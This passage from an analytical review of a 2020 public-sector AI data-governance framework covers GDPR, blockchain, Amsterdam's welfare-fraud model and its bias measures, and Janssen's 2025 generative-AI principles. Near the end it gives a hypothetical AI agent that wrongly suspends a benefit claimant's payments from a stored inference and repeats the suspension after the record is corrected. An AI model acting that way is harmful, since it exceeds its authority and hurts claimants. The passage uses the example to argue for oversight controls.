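Janssen and colleagues want a trusted framework to ensure that organisations share personal information only with consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is valid only if people give it freely, which the regulation's preamble says is unlikely when a public authority asks for it. In the childcare case, for example, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, pointed out that parents had no real choice about their data because most could not afford childcare without the benefit.

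Requiring consent would also defeat fraud detection, which Janssen and colleagues accept as a reason to share sensitive data, because people who commit fraud would refuse. A public body usually relies instead on a task that the law gives it. It must then show that it needs the data for that task, that the intrusion is proportionate and that no less intrusive way would work. The Dutch benefits division failed this test. Citizens still benefit from control in such cases because they can see and correct their data, even if they cannot refuse to share it. Using the wallet is voluntary, but people have little real choice if the alternative is a long queue at an office.

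The paper's case for blockchains has held up less well. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many participants hold copies of and whose past entries are practically impossible to change. In 2020, Janssen and colleagues wrote that blockchains were replacing the trusted third parties that use certificates to prove where data came from. They considered blockchains less vulnerable because they have no single point of failure. But the European wallet does not need a blockchain. A service checks the issuer's signature against official lists of trusted issuers, which is close to the older certificate method.

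Data protection law is a further obstacle to using a blockchain. People have the right to have wrong data corrected and, in many cases, to have data deleted, which is difficult if nobody can change an entry. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, put guidelines out for consultation in April 2025 that advised organisations to avoid storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. It also said that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the law. Encryption does not solve the problem, because encrypted personal data is still personal data. An organisation can keep the data elsewhere and use the blockchain only to prove that nobody has altered it, but it should first ask whether an ordinary database would do. The Dutch benefits division took years to delete second nationalities from a system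 that allowed deletion, and on a blockchain they might have been permanent.

### Usefulness as a counterweight

The thirteenth principle, usefulness, is that agencies should treat data as a valuable asset that algorithmic systems can use. Without it, an agency that followed the earlier principles might restrict its data so tightly that nobody could use it. Janssen and colleagues take the principle from Sharon Dawes, who argued in 2010 that usefulness and stewardship complement each other.

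Janssen and colleagues acknowledge that protecting data and sharing it can conflict. A steward worried about the risks may withhold information, which reduces transparency and accountability, while one keen to make data useful may break data protection rules. They don't say which principle should prevail. The necessity test from data protection law offers a way to decide, provided that the agency asks for evidence that the data is useful. Dutch fraud staff believed that nationality was useful because it could show how similar a group of suspects was, but their own searches did not support this.

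Sharing more data can also protect people. When HMRC compared travel records with payroll data in its pilot, it cleared 12 per cent of the matches before contacting anyone. The payroll data spared innocent families from having to prove that they still lived in Britain, but a strict reading of "need to know" might have ruled out its use.

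## How the framework has been tested, used and revised

### Roads and electricity

The closest thing to a test of the 2020 paper's principles appeared later that year. In *Trusted decision-making*, Brous and Janssen (2020) compared two data science projects to see whether organisations with established data governance are more likely to trust the results. Six months after each project ended, they interviewed two data scientists, a data architect and two data governance officers.

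The first project belonged to a European public body that maintains national highways and spends about €200 million a year on asphalt. It wastes money if it repairs a road too early and has to pay for emergency repairs if it waits too long. According to one interviewee, its traditional predictions of how long asphalt would last had been right a third of the time. The new model combined more than 40 datasets, including inspections, traffic and weather, and doubled the consistency of the predictions. The organisation had made data owners (roughly the stewards of the 2020 paper) responsible for the quality of their data and measured that quality in a standard way, and managers adopted the model.

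In the second project, a company that runs an electricity grid wanted to detect electricity theft. It had a data governance team under a chief data officer, but Brous and Janssen did not count its governance as established. The data came without documentation, and some columns were mislabelled. During the project, the company sold the subsidiary that supplied the data, and afterwards nobody could say for certain how the data had been put together. After 18 months the team had a model that greatly outperformed the commercial product already in use, but the energy managers rejected it because they considered the data unreliable. The data scientists objected that the commercial product used the same data, and they suspected that the managers did not want to admit they had wasted millions on the product.

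Brous and Janssen conclude that an organisation needs mature data governance before it can trust such results enough to use them. Two cases are weak evidence for that, especially as both researchers had co-written the 2020 paper. The organisations also differed in ways other than data governance. Better predictions saved the road authority money, while stopping theft mostly benefited parties other than the grid company, whose managers had already bought a rival product. Judging by their job titles, none of the ten interviewees had decided whether to adopt a model. All of them already knew the outcome when they described the governance behind it.

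The study is even weaker evidence for the thirteen principles, because Brous and Janssen did not examine them one by one. They also measured whether managers accepted a model, not whether it was correct. Managers can adopt a bad model, or reject a good one, as the grid company may have done.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam collected better evidence because it measured how often its model was wrong. The city wanted a fair way to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation; it was not trying to apply the 2020 framework. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the attempt with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their story appears in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the calculations are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare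 fraud algorithm*.

The city nevertheless did much of what Janssen and colleagues recommend. Its model, Smart Check, took data from the applications and the population register, which is a base registry. It used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age. The algorithm, an "explainable boosting machine", added up separate contributions from the characteristics so that staff could see what raised a score. The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and an employee had to confirm each flag before an investigation began, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register.

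The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators checked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The original model turned out to be biased, but the size and even the direction of the bias depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for it:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
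|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to receive a wrong flag. On the false positive rate, which counts only people whose applications did not deserve investigation, they were about 70 per cent more likely. Yet flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

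The measures give different results because the share of applications that deserved investigation differed between the groups. Going by the figures, it was about 47 per cent for the Dutch applications in this data and 60 per cent for the others. Bias may account for part of this difference, because the city admitted that deciding which applications deserved investigation involved subjective judgement.

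The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The disadvantage of full-time parents, whom the city had not considered in its bias analysis, also grew.

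In the summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. In internal tests the model had been 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it was hardly better at finding the right cases and led to more investigations. Its bias had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men, though with so few applications, chance may account for part of these differences. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. It had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

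According to Lighthouse Reports, the additional flags probably arose because the score at which the model flagged someone was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flag only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold would have been an easy fix, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Janssen and colleagues had advised agencies to check how closely new data resembles the training data, and the city might have noticed the threshold problem if it had done so.

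Testing for bias before launch was therefore not enough in Amsterdam, even though the city was unusually thorough. Continued monitoring, which the second principle requires, exposed the problems before the city adopted the model permanently.

The city also could not use bias tests to decide whether it should score applicants at all. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop some variables, but still asked it in March 2022 to abandon the project. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The 2020 framework gives such a body no formal role. However, the caseworkers the model would have replaced were also biased against some groups, namely women and Dutch nationals, and the city went back to relying on them. If an agency tests only its algorithms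 for bias, it may keep a human procedure that is no fairer.

The journalists' access resembled the access that Janssen and colleagues want to give "controlled groups". Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent it their code, and officials ran it and returned the totals. This was the first such arrangement the journalists knew of, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The arrangement had two weaknesses. The journalists had to trust the totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The city had, for example, lost track of exactly which cases it had used for training and which for testing.

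The public register's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. But it still presents the model as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it doesn't mention the pilot's results.

### Who uses the paper

The 2020 paper is clearly one of the better-known works in its field. Gdańsk University of Technology's repository gives an undated count of 236 citations in both Crossref and Scopus, two databases of academic publications. In *Mapping the evolution of data governance scientific research*, Hassani, Huang and MacFeely (2025) counted 3,543 publications on data governance from 2007 to July 2024, with an average of seven citations each. The comparison is rough because they used a different database and included publications too new to have gathered many citations.

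Citations show that researchers know the paper, but they don't show that anyone follows its advice. The early ones listed in Exaly's *Citation Report* include an article on digital marketing and a chapter on AI in Africa. Brous and Janssen make more use of the paper, taking up its suggestion that organisations need data governance before they can trust the results of data science, and its view that audits are needed alongside incentives. But even they do not use the thirteen principles as a checklist for judging an organisation.

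Public managers can read a short French summary of the paper, *La gouvernance des données de l’intelligence artificielle*, from the research chair on public administration in the digital age at Université Laval in Canada. It recommends that one organisation manage each set of data while others use it, and that all officials receive training in data quality and sharing. It omits the list of thirteen principles, bug bounties and self-sovereign identity. It also describes the paper as conceptual and says that it identifies no limitations. That is slightly unfair to Janssen and colleagues, who admitted that good practices were scarce and that there was no consensus on how to build trusted frameworks.

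*Successful data governance in the public sector* (2026), by the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, calls for clear responsibilities, common standards and rewards for good behaviour, as the 2020 framework does. TNO took these lessons from academic literature but does not name the 2020 paper, so the similarity does not prove that the framework influenced it. Similarities with the EU's AI Act and digital identity wallet don't prove influence either, because their drafters could have drawn on existing data protection law and older research.

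### Whether the data problems persist

The problems that Janssen and colleagues described in 2020 still appear in newer research. For *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 studies of AI and public-sector data, and asked 21 experts to correct and complete the resulting list of problems. The final list has 13 challenges, including poor data quality, unclear responsibilities, reluctance to share data between agencies, and doubts about who is accountable for decisions.

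This evidence is largely independent of the 2020 paper. One of the article's ten authors works at Delft, Janssen's university, and the article cites other work by Janssen. Its reference list does not include the 2020 paper, but the 43 reviewed studies are listed separately. The studies date from 2010 to 2024, so the review cannot show whether matters have improved since 2020. Nikiforova and colleagues acknowledge that academic literature may overrepresent conceptual work, so some of the studies may repeat claims about a problem that their authors did not observe themselves.

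Several of their challenges match none of the thirteen principles: outdated computers, dependence on a single supplier, high costs, energy use and officials' lack of knowledge about data and AI. These affect whether an agency can follow the principles. For instance, a steward who doesn't understand how a model uses an address will struggle to judge which errors are urgent.

Nikiforova and colleagues also consider why known problems persist. Agencies respond to legal requirements, professional norms and what other agencies do, and any of these can matter more to them than whether a measure works. By that reasoning, an agency might appoint a data steward because other agencies have one, but give the steward no authority.

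### Janssen's revision for generative AI

Janssen returned to the subject as sole author in *Responsible governance of generative AI* (Janssen, 2025). Generative AI produces new text, images or code, often with a large language model, and officials can use it to draft policy documents or even legislation. He argues that governance should now start from public values and what society expects rather than from data or technology. An agency can obey the law and still make decisions that the public finds unacceptable. One of his examples, the Dutch tax authority, fits this point poorly because the data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful.

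Janssen describes an organisation that uses generative AI as a complex adaptive system, in which many people, programs and organisations react to one another and the overall result is hard to predict from any one of them. For example, a supplier updates its model, officials discover a new use for it, citizens complain, and the agency changes its rules, which changes how officials use the model. Because no one involved can control the whole system, Janssen wants governance to guide behaviour with a few simple principles and to change along with the system. Before adding rules, an agency should try to simplify the system and ask whether governance can solve the problem at all.

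He lists seven principles. Most have a counterpart in the 2020 paper, though not always among its thirteen principles:

| Janssen's principle (2025) | Closest counterpart in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Start from public values | Society's values underlie the model, but have no principle of their own |
| Know the original data and be able to trace it | Collecting data at the source |
| Create ways of dealing with society | Appeals, and informing people when sharing data |
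| Assign people to defend opposing interests | Separation of concerns |
| Agree on joint accountability | Providers and operators share responsibilities |
| Use several lines of defence | Audits and sampling in addition to transparency |
| Learn from mistakes | Using appeals to improve the system |

The new theory therefore departs less from the 2020 framework than it appears to. Janssen and colleagues had already written in 2020 that complete control was unreachable and that society's values should guide governance. The main addition is that public values come first and may lead an agency to reject a system. Janssen suggests making a particular person responsible for each public value, such as non-discrimination, so that someone has a reason to say no. Amsterdam's Participation Council did object to a system, but its role was only advisory.

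The principles no longer include need to know, data separation, minimal access, distributed storage or citizens' control of their data, so protection against misuse of stored data has lost its prominence. Janssen does not say that they were wrong, and still includes privacy assessments and data stewards in a longer list of possible measures. An agency that keeps personal records still needs the earlier principles, whether or not it uses generative AI.

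Joint accountability is the most debatable of the seven. Janssen argues that developers and users often cannot predict or control what a learning system does, and that managers avoid responsibility for what they do not understand. He wants the supplier, the developer and the agency to jointly accept responsibility and analyse risks, and to answer to each other for the consequences. This could encourage them to share what they know. But a claimant with a wrong decision needs one organisation that must correct it, and three organisations that are accountable to each other may still send the claimant from one to the next. Janssen is concerned about a different problem, that partners who share responsibility will stop challenging each other, so he wants people to defend opposing interests. An agency could combine the two ideas by remaining fully answerable to the claimant and settling afterwards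 with its suppliers how to divide the blame.

His article is also conceptual, and he reports no agency that has applied the seven principles. He proposes trying them out by setting up the governance in a test environment to see whether it can deal with undesirable situations before the system affects anyone.

### Systems that generate, remember and act

The rules in the 2020 paper work best for a record that has a source, a steward and a storage location. Text from a language model has no source in this sense. The model may mix true statements with invented ones, and it can give different answers to the same question. If officials file its reports alongside their own, later systems may treat both as equally reliable. Training new models on such material can also make them worse, a problem known as model collapse. Janssen's principle of tracing data to its origin addresses this if the agency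 marks generated text when filing it, because it may be impossible to distinguish from officials' own writing later.

Systems that have memory and can take action are harder to govern. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that most organisations have no rule for how long a system may keep the contents of its memory, because nobody decided to store them. They also distinguish permission to see data, which is all that traditional access rules cover, from permission to draw inferences, use other software and take action.

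An AI agent, a program that can carry out several steps by itself, might read a travel record for a benefits office, infer that a claimant has emigrated, store that conclusion and suspend her payments. The travel record may be accurate and the agent may have been allowed to read it, so "need to know" and "evaluate data quality" would not prevent the mistake. If the claimant proves that she came home by another route, a steward can add the missing journey to the record. But the agent may still have its old conclusion stored and suspend her payments again the next month.

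The suspension also creates new data. If the claimant misses a letter and does not reply, the agent could treat her silence as further evidence that she has left. Darapaneni and colleagues describe this as a loop in which data leads to actions that produce more data, so governing only the original records leaves most of the process unsupervised.

Some of the 2020 principles can be extended to an agent that handles claimants' payments. Under "separation of concerns", the agent could propose a suspension while an official or a separate system approves it. "Minimise authorisation" could apply to actions as well as data, so that the agent may write to a claimant but not stop a payment. "Data stewards" could cover what the agent remembers. Each stored conclusion would have an expiry date and a link to the records behind it, and correcting one of those records would cancel the conclusion. The agency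 would also have to log each step from the record to the payment, or an official who wanted to reverse a suspension might not find out what caused it.

It is less clear when these duties should begin. A system may generate millions of statements a day, more than a steward can check. Darapaneni and colleagues ask whether governance should start when a system creates, stores or shares information, or when someone relies or acts on it, but they leave the question open. A benefits agency could reasonably apply its strictest checks just before a payment changes. It would still need some control over stored conclusions, because a caseworker who reads "probably emigrated" in a file may treat the claimant differently even if the agent never changes her payments.
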